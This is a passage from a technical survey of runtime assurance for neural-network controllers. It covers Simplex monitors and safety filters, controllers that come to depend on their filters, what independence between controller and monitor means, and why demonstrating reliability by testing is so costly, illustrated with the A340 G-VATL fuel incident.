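An older result points the other way. In 2021, *SafetyNet* cut collisions by 95%, from 91.5 to 4.6 per 1,000 simulated miles. The paper also tested planners trained on four amounts of human driving, from 5 to 300 hours. Planners trained on less than 50 hours drove much worse, but with the fallback layer, collisions stayed close to zero for all of them.

The difference between the two monitors may explain this. SafetyNet's layer checks the whole planned trajectory for collisions, traffic violations and physically impossible movements, then substitutes the most similar trajectory that passes. It can therefore correct many kinds of mistake before the car is in danger, whereas the lidar monitor could only brake at the last moment. But the collision rate could change by a large factor and still look "close to zero" on a chart that also shows unprotected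 planners. It would double, for example, if coverage fell from 95% to 90%.

The simulation also left out perception errors, an important way for both parts to fail. SafetyNet's planner and fallback layer use the same perception output, and the simulator replayed recordings of that output as if they were correct. If the perception system had missed an object, the object was absent from the simulation and the car could not hit it. The measured coverage does not account for such failures, which belong in M₁, the rate of failures from shared parts.

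Some planning mistakes also got past the layer. In one, the planner had already brought the car close to the line between the lanes when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed. The layer did not limit how close the car could get to that line.

The researchers then drove more than 150 miles in San Francisco with safety drivers, and the fallback layer was in control for about 7.9% of the time. Because that figure measures time in control and includes any unnecessary interventions, it is not a demand rate. The drive also could not confirm the simulated collision rate of one in about 217 miles.

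### Detecting a failure and preventing it

A monitor can recognise nearly every dangerous situation and still prevent fewer than half of the accidents. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal, 2024) studied TaxiNet, a network that helps steer a small Cessna along a runway. TaxiNet uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline, and a simple formula turns these estimates into a steering command.

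The researchers used a flight simulator to compute the starting states from which the aircraft would leave the runway within ten seconds. In one of the surprising failures, which occurred in the morning, the network misidentified a marking at the side of the runway as the centreline and steered the aircraft off the runway. From the same position at night, the marking was too dark to cause this error, and the aircraft taxied safely.

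A second network learned to recognise camera images from the dangerous states. The test covered five runways, two of them new to the network, in evening light that was not in its training data. The network flagged 98.0% of the dangerous images. A stricter threshold increased this to 99.2%, but the share of all images classified correctly fell from 94.3% to 89.8% because the network flagged more safe ones. At San Francisco airport, one of the new runways, it flagged 99.9% of the dangerous images but classified only about 71% of all images correctly, so the aircraft would often slow down there unnecessarily.

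The stricter threshold was meant to guarantee that the detector found at least 99.5% of dangerous images. The guarantee requires new images to come from the same distribution as those used to set the threshold, and images of a new runway don't. At Newark, the other new runway, the detector found 98.1% in clear weather, missing almost four times as many as the guarantee allows. Adding some images from the test conditions to the calibration data raised the average over all the runways to 99.5%, but engineers can do this only for runways they already know about.

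When the detector flagged an image, the fallback slowed the aircraft by 0.01 m/s, and it kept doing so until the images looked safe again. This protection reduced the share of dangerous starting states by 42%, from 25.75% to 14.83%.

The weak fallback probably explains much of the gap between 99% detection and a 42% reduction. The system could process 25 images a second, so the aircraft slowed by at most 0.25 m/s each second. Stopping from its taxiing speed of 5 m/s would take 20 seconds and 50 m, but the edge of one test runway was 10 m from the centreline. Some starting states were also too close to the edge for the aircraft to turn away in time. In the event tree, m was small but f was large, and a better detector would not have reduced f.

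Neither percentage is a failure rate per hour. The 14.83% is a share of the volume of possible states, and it weights positions near the edge and on the centreline equally, although a taxiing aircraft should spend far more time on the centreline. The detection rate is a share of single images. Successive images look almost the same, so a detector that misses one is likely to miss the next, and a detector that catches 99% of images could catch a much lower share of demands.

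The study's results also suggest that two popular kinds of monitor can miss failures. One compares the outputs of several copies of a network and raises an alarm when they disagree. Five copies of TaxiNet with different initial weights sometimes agreed confidently on a wrong answer. The other looks for large errors in the network's estimates. Chakraborty and colleagues found that the rest of the system corrected some large errors, while some small ones grew until the aircraft left the runway.

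### Demonstrations without a failure count

Some hardware tests show that a switch can work but don't measure how often it does. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes Simplex systems built for an inverted pendulum and a small wheeled rover. In both, a hypervisor (software that divides one computer into isolated parts) kept the neural network from interfering with the monitor.

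When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor ordered a stop within 100 milliseconds, the interval between lidar readings. In another test, they simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands. The monitor limited the speed near the walls, and the rover completed its course.

The 100 milliseconds is a reaction time, and the study doesn't compare failures with and without the monitor, so we can't calculate coverage from it. Some design choices would probably affect coverage. The pendulum's monitor checks only the present state, while a safety proof requires it to check the next one. The researchers acknowledge this and report that it never caused a problem in their experiments. On the rover, they made the side safety zones smaller than they otherwise would have, because the corridor was only about two metres wide and larger zones would have caused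 many false stops.

The timing measurements also show that a fast system may have little time to spare. The pendulum's network had 4 milliseconds to return each command, and the slowest of 10,000 cycles took 3.98. A late command would make the monitor switch to the fallback, so it would add a false alarm rather than a missed demand.

### Controllers trained behind a monitor

Engineers may also want a monitor during training, so that a real robot doesn't damage itself while it learns. But as the pendulum tests by Phan and colleagues showed, the network may then never learn to avoid the mistakes that the monitor corrects. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues trained 880 controllers to investigate this in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022). (An ablation study removes one component at a time to find out what each contributes.) They tested the finished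 controllers with and without the monitor, and concluded that networks "sometimes" come to depend on it.

The table gives results for one learning algorithm and one kind of Simplex monitor. In the docking tasks, a spacecraft had to get within 20 m of another at less than 0.2 m/s, while the monitor enforced a speed limit that fell as the two came closer.

| Task | Penalty for each intervention during training? | Success with the monitor | Success without it |
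|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Each row averages ten networks that differed only in their random seed, and only some networks within a row became dependent. Failures include running out of time and drifting too far away, so the drop from 92% to 34% does not reflect crashes alone. Across all the experiments, the most effective method was to train without a monitor and penalise unsafe behaviour. Where training itself has to be safe, Hamilton and colleagues recommend using a monitor and penalising each intervention. They also found that a Simplex switch caused less dependence than a barrier filter. They attribute this to the switch intervening later,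 which lets the network explore more.

Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) found a much stronger effect in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*. They used a standard learning algorithm to train teams of three simulated robots to cross a space with four obstacles while a barrier filter corrected the robots' commands. When they removed the filter after training, every robot still reached its goal, but there was a collision in 98.3% of the episodes. The network had learned to reach the goals but relied on the filter to avoid collisions.

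Gadipudi and colleagues identify two causes. The filter turns many different unsafe commands into the same safe one, so the learning algorithm associates the unsafe commands with good results. The filter also keeps the robots away from near-collisions, so the training data contain few examples of escaping one. An algorithm that learned only from the corrected commands avoided the first problem, and collisions fell to 8.0%, but when the researchers tested that network with 16 robots in the same space, every episode had a collision. Penalising interventions and rewarding distance from obstacles reduced collisions among three robots to 44%, but only 11% of the robots then reached their goals.

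Their own method also runs the filter on thousands of invented near-collisions and trains the network to copy its outputs. The three-robot teams then had no collisions without the filter, and teams of 16 had collisions in 7% of episodes. Across all the training settings, the method had no collisions in 1,800 episodes in which the robots sensed only their surroundings. By the 3/n rule, this supports a collision probability below about one in 600 per episode. Even if each episode lasted a minute, that would only show a rate below about one collision per ten hours.

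Other researchers see no harm in a network depending on its filter, as long as the filter stays in place. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a network trained and used with the same filter can eventually perform as well as one trained with the safety constraints in mind. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains robots to "cooperate with the filter" by choosing tactics that avoid unnecessary overrides, and describes using the same filter in training and service as critical. Such a network may rely on its monitor constantly. In a pendulum test from *Learning When to Act* (2026), the monitor intervened on 80.6% of steps.

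Whether this is acceptable depends on how engineers divide the failure budget. Under the no-credit policy, a network's dependence on the monitor mainly reduces performance, as long as frequent interventions add no risk of their own. Under shared credit, engineers credit the network only for how it would behave without the monitor. A network that collides in 98.3% of episodes on its own gets almost no credit, even if it never collides with the filter on.

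Training with a monitor can also distort the measured coverage. If a network relies on the filter to avoid obstacles, most of its demands are ones the filter handles well, so the filter's measured coverage will be high. If training penalises each intervention, the network learns to avoid those demands first, and the ones that remain may be mostly those the monitor misses. Terrosi and colleagues raise this possibility and propose testing whether training on a monitor's alarms makes the loss of coverage worse. Coverage could be much lower for the penalised network even if that network is safer, so engineers should compare versions by the accident rate of the whole system.

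## What independence must be shown, and how can it be shown?

Engineers use the word "independence" for at least five claims about a neural controller and the monitor that guards against its errors:

- Their failures coincide no more often than chance predicts.
- A fault on the network's side cannot spread to the monitor.
- Different people developed them, with different tools and data.
- They use different sensors.
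- Their safety evidence relies on different assumptions, such as different plant models.

Multiplying the demand rate λ by a separately measured miss probability m is valid only if the claim about coinciding failures holds. The other four claims make it more plausible but do not establish it. For example, the 27 student programs came from separate developers and still failed together. The lidar monitor in the driving experiment used a different sensor from the network and still lost coverage as the network improved.

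### What each policy needs

Under the no-credit policy, it does not matter whether failures of the monitor and the fallback coincide with the network's, because the calculation already allows for a network that always fails. But the proof covers only the commands the network might issue. If the network could also overwrite the monitor's memory or use up its computing time, the proof would no longer apply, so engineers must show that faults cannot spread.

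The monitor and the network may share sensors and assumptions under this policy, but those the monitor uses must be good enough on their own. A wrong distance reading that stops the monitor from acting counts in full against the failure budget, whether or not the network received the same reading. The limit on sensor errors must also hold wherever the network might take the vehicle. For example, a network that often drove into low sun would expose a camera-based monitor to its worst conditions.

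Shared credit needs more:

| Claim | No credit | Shared credit |
|---|---|---|
| Failures do not coincide | Not needed | Needed, unless engineers measure m on this network's own failures or the monitor is possibly perfect |
| Faults do not spread | Needed | Needed |
| Separate development | Not needed | Supporting evidence only |
| Separate sensors | Not needed, but the monitor's sensors must be good enough for the whole target | Needed, or shared sensor errors count in M₁ |
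| Separate assumptions | Not needed, but the monitor's assumptions must hold | Needed, or errors in shared assumptions count in M₁ |

Neither policy requires the monitor and the fallback to fail independently. Both have to work, so the chance that at least one fails is at most m + f, however closely their failures are linked. The two can share a computer or a sensor, as long as engineers estimate f for the states in which the monitor hands over control.

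### The usual evidence and its limits

In a dependent failure analysis, engineers list what the two sides share, such as a power supply, clock, sensor, compiler or requirements document, and the ways a fault could pass from one side to the other. For each item, they remove the dependence, add a safeguard or argue that the risk is acceptable. With a neural controller, the list should include training data, simulators and the plant model. The analysis produces a list of causes rather than a probability, and the list includes only the causes that the engineers thought of.

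Partitioning limits the spread of faults by giving each program its own memory and its own share of processing time, as the hypervisor did in the pendulum and rover tests. Engineers can test a partition by making the neural network's program try to write outside its memory or run too long. They also have to check for delays, because a busy network can slow the monitor by crowding a shared memory connection. Even a perfect partition doesn't prevent the same wrong sensor reading from reaching both the network and the monitor.

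In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli accept that computers in separate, shielded boxes with separate power supplies can reasonably be assumed to break down independently. They do not extend this assumption to design flaws, which identical processors share. Using two different types of processor helps against flaws in the chips, but not against an error in a formula that both evaluate.

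Different sensors fail for different physical reasons. Engineers can list those reasons and look for joint failures in recorded data, but the recordings may not include rare weather that affects every sensor.

Formally proving the monitor correct avoids the question of coinciding failures, because a perfect monitor catches every failure it is supposed to catch. Littlewood and Rushby also mention tools that generate a provably correct monitor from a formal statement of the property it checks. With either method, the property itself may be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby advise taking the property from the safety case, the structured argument that the whole system is safe, because the requirements for individual programs often contain the faults.

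### The A340 fuel incident

The Airbus A340 with registration G-VATL, which had two engines run short of fuel in February 2005, had several safeguards in separate equipment. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), in *Aircraft Accident Report 4/2007* (2007), reconstructed why none of them warned the crew:

1. The fuel-control computer in command should have reported that fuel was no longer moving between the tanks. It was probably still generating the right warnings, but its data links to the warning computer had failed.
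2. A second fuel-control computer should have taken over. The takeover rule compared the "health" of the two, and the second computer probably had the lower rating.
3. A processor inside the commanding computer calculated the fuel quantity with a different algorithm. It should have shut that computer down when no low-fuel warning went out, but errors in that version of the software prevented this.
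4. A separate unit had its own low-fuel signal, but the warning computer discarded it because at least one fuel-control computer still seemed to be working.

The first warning was due almost eight hours before the engine lost power. At the rate the tank was emptying, the separate unit's signal would have come 20 to 25 minutes before the power loss. More than 11 tonnes of fuel remained in the centre and tail tanks.

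The separate unit was useless here, however reliable it was, because the failure it guarded against also switched off its warning. In the event tree, m was close to 1 for this kind of failure. Littlewood and Rushby trace the problem to one mistaken idea of what makes a fuel-control computer healthy. That idea affected the requirements of both the fuel-control computers and the warning computer, so putting them in separate boxes could not help. The equivalent mistake in runtime assurance would be to let the network's reported confidence, or the status of its computer, determine whether the switch acts on the monitor's output.

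False alarms had also weakened the human safeguard. Crews could expect a fault message from one of the fuel-control computers on about half of their flights, and maintenance staff largely ignored these messages.

The AAIB recommended that the separate signal always trigger a warning, whatever the state of the other computers. It noted that European rules required an independent low-fuel warning on small aeroplanes and helicopters but not on large aeroplanes. The aviation news outlet FlightGlobal describes a similar weakness in the crash of a Tuninter aircraft six months later, when a fuel gauge that wrongly showed enough fuel also kept the low-fuel warning silent. The European regulator EASA agreed that such warnings should be independent of the gauges. Its *CS-25 Amendment 12 Explanatory Note* (2012) introduces a rule requiring large aeroplanes to alert crews to low fuel, trapped fuel, leaks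 and abnormal transfers.

### One plant model on both sides

The network's certificate and the recoverable set are both proofs about a plant model, so they may not be separate pieces of evidence. A good model is expensive to build and check, which gives a manufacturer good reason to use the same one for both. A single error in that model can then cause the network to fail and the protection to act too late.

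In the earlier example, the car travels at 20 m/s towards an obstacle, with a model that assumes braking at 6 m/s². The monitor switches at 37.3 m from the obstacle, which includes 4 m for the delay. If the network has learned to start braking at 45 m and the model is right, the car stops with almost 12 m to spare.

Now suppose the brakes can manage only 4 m/s². Stopping takes

20² / (2 × 4) = 50 m,

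and with the delay the monitor would have to switch at 54 m. The network starts braking at 45 m, which is already too late. The monitor still uses the old model, so it sees no problem until about 18 m from the obstacle. When it finally switches, the fallback cannot brake any harder than the network is already braking, and the car hits the obstacle at about 6 m/s. If the network had not braked at all, the monitor would have switched at 37.3 m and the car would have hit the obstacle at about 11.5 m/s.

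Such an error can easily dominate the failure budget. Suppose that, when the model is right, the network fails in one approach in 10,000 and the protection misses one such failure in 1,000. The product is 10⁻⁷ per approach. If there is a 10⁻³ chance that the brakes are this much weaker than the model assumes, and both sides then fail, the total is

10⁻³ + (1 − 10⁻³) × 10⁻⁷ ≈ 1.0001 × 10⁻³.

This is 10,000 times the product, so even a monitor that was perfect within the model would reduce it by only 0.01%. If just one such error in 100 led to a crash, the total would still be about 10⁻⁵, or 100 times the product.

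The 10⁻³ can mean two things. It may be the share of approaches that happen on a slippery road, in which case crashes occur now and then and engineers can estimate the rate from driving data. Or it may be the probability engineers assign to the model being wrong, for example because nobody measured how the brakes behave when hot. The average risk is the same, but in the second case either the whole fleet is safe in this respect or none of it is.

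This risk remains under the no-credit policy. Safety no longer depends on the network's certificate, but the recoverable set still depends on the model, so model error counts toward η, the chance that the design-time proof does not hold.

The effect can be large. Jäger and colleagues tested a delivery robot with a one-step lookahead that had kept it within a metre of its path in simulation, but the real robot strayed as far as 11.4 m.

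### Margins, second models and online checks

The simplest remedy is to add a margin. If the monitor assumes braking at 4 m/s², it switches at 54 m and handles this error. For ice, with braking at perhaps 2 m/s², it would have to switch at 104 m. Switching that early on a dry road would constantly interrupt a network that was driving well.

A margin is more useful if only the monitor has it. Engineers can certify the network for the expected braking of 6 m/s² and compute the monitor's recoverable set for 4 m/s². If the true value is 5 m/s², the network's certificate no longer holds and demands become more frequent, but the monitor still acts in time. Only braking weaker than 4 m/s² invalidates both the certificate and the recoverable set, so M₁ has to include only that possibility.

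A sufficient margin is hard to determine. Jäger and colleagues chose theirs using a more detailed simulator, with wheel slip and sensor noise. Looking ten steps ahead was sufficient in that simulator, but the real robot needed 15. With 15 steps, the robot stayed within its limit in all 70 interventions on the circular test tracks. By the 3/n rule, that supports only a failure probability below about 4% per intervention, and only for the kind of steering fault they injected.

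A second remedy is to have two teams build separate models from separate measurements, and to switch if either model predicts that the fallback will soon be unable to recover. An optimistic error in one model then does harm only if the other model is also too optimistic. But the difficulty theory applies to modellers as well as programmers. If both teams test new tyres on a dry track, both will overestimate how well the car brakes on a wet road. The monitor also raises a false alarm whenever either model does.

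The third remedy is to check the model while the system runs. At each step, the monitor compares the measured state with the range the model predicted. A reading outside that range means a premise of the proof has failed, perhaps because the disturbance exceeded its limit. The system can then slow down or use a smaller recoverable set.

This works best for disturbances that act all the time, such as a crosswind. It works badly for brakes because a car braking gently, at 1 m/s², behaves almost the same on a dry road and a wet one. The difference appears only near the braking limit, and a car that detects it 37 m from the obstacle needs 50 m to stop.

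*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods for this kind of sudden change. They point out that a loss of road friction changes which states a car can reach, but not necessarily which states are safe. A fallback designed for the new condition helps only if the car detects the condition reliably. The alternative is to keep a safe response available for every condition that is still possible. In the example, the car would slow to about 16.5 m/s until it had confirmed that the road was dry. At that speed, even with the weaker braking, it could stop within the same 37.3 m, including the distance travelled during the delay.

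Estimates made while driving also have errors. The delivery robot's monitor estimates how sharply the path bends by fitting a circle to nearby points. Using many points smooths out sensor noise but can underestimate a sharp bend, which makes the monitor too permissive. Fewer points follow the bend better but cause false alarms. Jäger and colleagues chose many points for the real robot.

### What testing costs

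Testing the protection on the network's own failures avoids the need to assume that failures do not coincide. The cost follows from the 3/n rule, which comes from a short calculation. If the protection misses each demand with probability p, the chance that it misses none of n independent demands is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e⁻ⁿᵖ. This falls to 5% when

n = ln(20) / p ≈ 3/p.

To support a miss probability of 10⁻³ at 95% confidence, engineers need about 3,000 demands without a miss. If one miss occurs, the number rises to about 4,700. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that 95% confidence means a test with so few misses would happen at most 5% of the time if the true rate were above the bound. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound.

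In normal operation, 3,000 demands take a long time to arrive:

| Demands per hour | Hours needed for 3,000 demands | Years for one vehicle running non-stop |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 300,000 | 34 |
| 10⁻³ | 3 million | 340 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 30 million | 3,400 |

Terrosi and colleagues note that estimating λ and m separately should need much less testing than testing the whole system, but this is true only if engineers can produce demands faster than they occur naturally. At the natural rate of λ, collecting 3/m demands takes 3/(λm) hours, exactly as long as demonstrating an accident rate of λm by testing the whole system. With λ = 10⁻⁴ per hour and m = 10⁻³, both take 30 million hours.

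They can do this by staging demands. At five minutes each, 3,000 staged encounters take 250 hours, but they may not resemble the situations in which this network fails. They could instead let the network drive in simulation until it makes its own mistakes. A thousand computers, each running ten times faster than real time, would simulate 30 million hours in about four months. A large company could do this, but the simulator also contains a plant model. If that model assumes the same 6 m/s² as the proofs, the simulation will agree with them even if the assumption is wrong.

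Records from real operation are hard to interpret. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, explain that an intervention prevents engineers from seeing what would have happened without it, and so whether it was necessary. If the monitor brakes and there is no crash, the network may have been about to cause one or about to brake itself. Engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened, which again requires a model. Successive decisions are also linked, so treating them as independent trials is at best an approximation.

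Salako and Muhammad give an invented example in which a monitor makes 50,000 decisions, including two false alarms and two misses. The monitor is right 99.99% of the time, but if only 100 of the decisions concern real demands, it misses 2% of them. They show that if a log records only the number of errors and not their type, unreliable software can look safe even when the assessor tries to be cautious.

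### Butler and Finelli's argument

Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, argue that no feasible test can establish independence at the level of reliability aviation requires. They wrote about conventional software, but their argument does not depend on how a program was produced.

A system allowed to fail with probability 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure. Redundancy seems to avoid the need for such long tests. Suppose three programs vote once a second, and each gives a wrong answer to one input in a million. If they fail independently, the system fails about 10⁻⁸ times per hour. Without independence, the rate could be anywhere from zero to about 10⁻² per hour.

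To find where the system lies in that range, engineers have to know how often two programs fail together. When both fail, the system fails, so joint failures must be as rare as the system's target requires, and measuring their rate takes as long as testing the whole system.

A test that shows no joint failures can also mislead. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours, and two of them fail together once in ten million hours. The chance of no joint failure in 100 years of testing is about 92%. Engineers who took that result as evidence of independence would calculate a failure rate of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, but the true rate would be more than 300 times higher. Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can refute independence at moderate reliability but can never confirm it at very high reliability.

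Butler and Finelli leave open the possibility of a different formula whose terms engineers could estimate with a moderate amount of testing. Littlewood and Rushby's theorem about a possibly perfect monitor is arguably such a formula, but it relies on expert judgement where Butler and Finelli wanted a test, and M₁ still has to be as small as the target.

Engineers can also use Bayesian methods to combine tests with earlier evidence. But when the data contain few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the assessor's prior beliefs. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) therefore uses conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only a few beliefs and the method assumes the most pessimistic complete set of beliefs that fits them.

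Suppose an assessor starts with a probability s that the monitor never misses a demand. In the worst case, all the remaining probability lies just above the bound p. Reaching 95% confidence in the bound then takes

n ≈ ln(19(1 − s)/s) / p

demands without a miss. For p = 10⁻³, an assessor who starts at s = 0.9 needs about 750 demands instead of 3,000. One who starts at 0.5 needs about 2,900, so a weak belief saves almost nothing. The saving is only as good as the evidence behind the 0.9.

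In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) also disagrees with a blanket rejection of quantifying software reliability. Ashmore shows that engineers can do it in at least one meaningful case, but accepts that it is unlikely to be practical in every case.

For runtime assurance, the best reply comes from Butler and Finelli's own figures, which show that testing time falls sharply when a system receives few inputs and engineers can test each one quickly. Their example takes over a million years at ten inputs a second, but only 16 days at one input a month with a tenth of a second per test. They set the second case aside because real-time control systems do not work this way. A monitor runs many times a second, but real demands on it are rare. If demands come once in 10,000 hours and the target is 10⁻⁹ accidents per hour, the protection may fail on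 one demand in 100,000. Supporting that claim takes 300,000 demands without a failure, which a thousand computers could finish in five hours if each simulated one demand a minute.

The real obstacle is therefore the simulation's validity rather than the number of tests. The simulated demands have to match those the network makes in operation, in kind and frequency, and the simulator's physics has to be right. No number of simulated runs can establish either, so Butler and Finelli's objection still applies in another form.

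### What to redo after retraining

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) sets out the rule that tests support a reliability claim only for the software version tested. For a monitored network, retraining also invalidates the estimate of the monitor's coverage, as the driving experiment showed.

How much work this causes depends on the policy:

| Evidence | No credit | Shared credit |
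|---|---|---|
| Proof of the monitor, switch and fallback | Keep, if the new network respects the limits the proof assumed | Keep, on the same condition |
| Partitioning and timing | Check again if the new network needs more memory or computing time | Same |
| Demand rate λ, including any certified probability | Not part of the safety case | Redo |
| Share of the network's failures that the monitor misses | Not part of the safety case | Redo |
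| Rate of false alarms and handovers | Redo, unless the budget allowed for constant handovers | Redo |
| Analysis of shared causes | Update for anything the monitor and fallback now share with the network | Update, including new training data and simulators |

False alarms appear under both policies because they depend on the network as well as the monitor. A retrained network that drives closer to the switching threshold will trigger more of them, even if it never makes a dangerous mistake.

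Under shared credit, a manufacturer may need more testing than it can complete between updates. If one demand occurs every 10,000 hours of driving, collecting 3,000 demands within a month would take about 41,000 vehicles driving day and night. Simulation is faster, but replaying the old network's failures is not enough. If the new network passes those cases, engineers learn that it no longer makes the old mistakes, but not how the monitor handles its new ones.

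*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) tries to carry over some of the old evidence by statistically combining data from before and after a change, assuming that the new situation is no worse than the old one. Its example is a self-driving vehicle that moves from autumn and winter to spring and summer, with no change to the network. If the network were retrained, the assumption would have to hold for the network and monitor together. Better driving by the network alone does not justify the assumption, because the monitor's coverage can fall at the same time.

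Engineers also cannot extrapolate from a series of improving versions. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to a program whose failure probability fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 per input over six stages of debugging. If the trend continued, the program would meet a target of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Retraining does not even guarantee a steady trend, as the setback at the third stage of the driving experiment showed.
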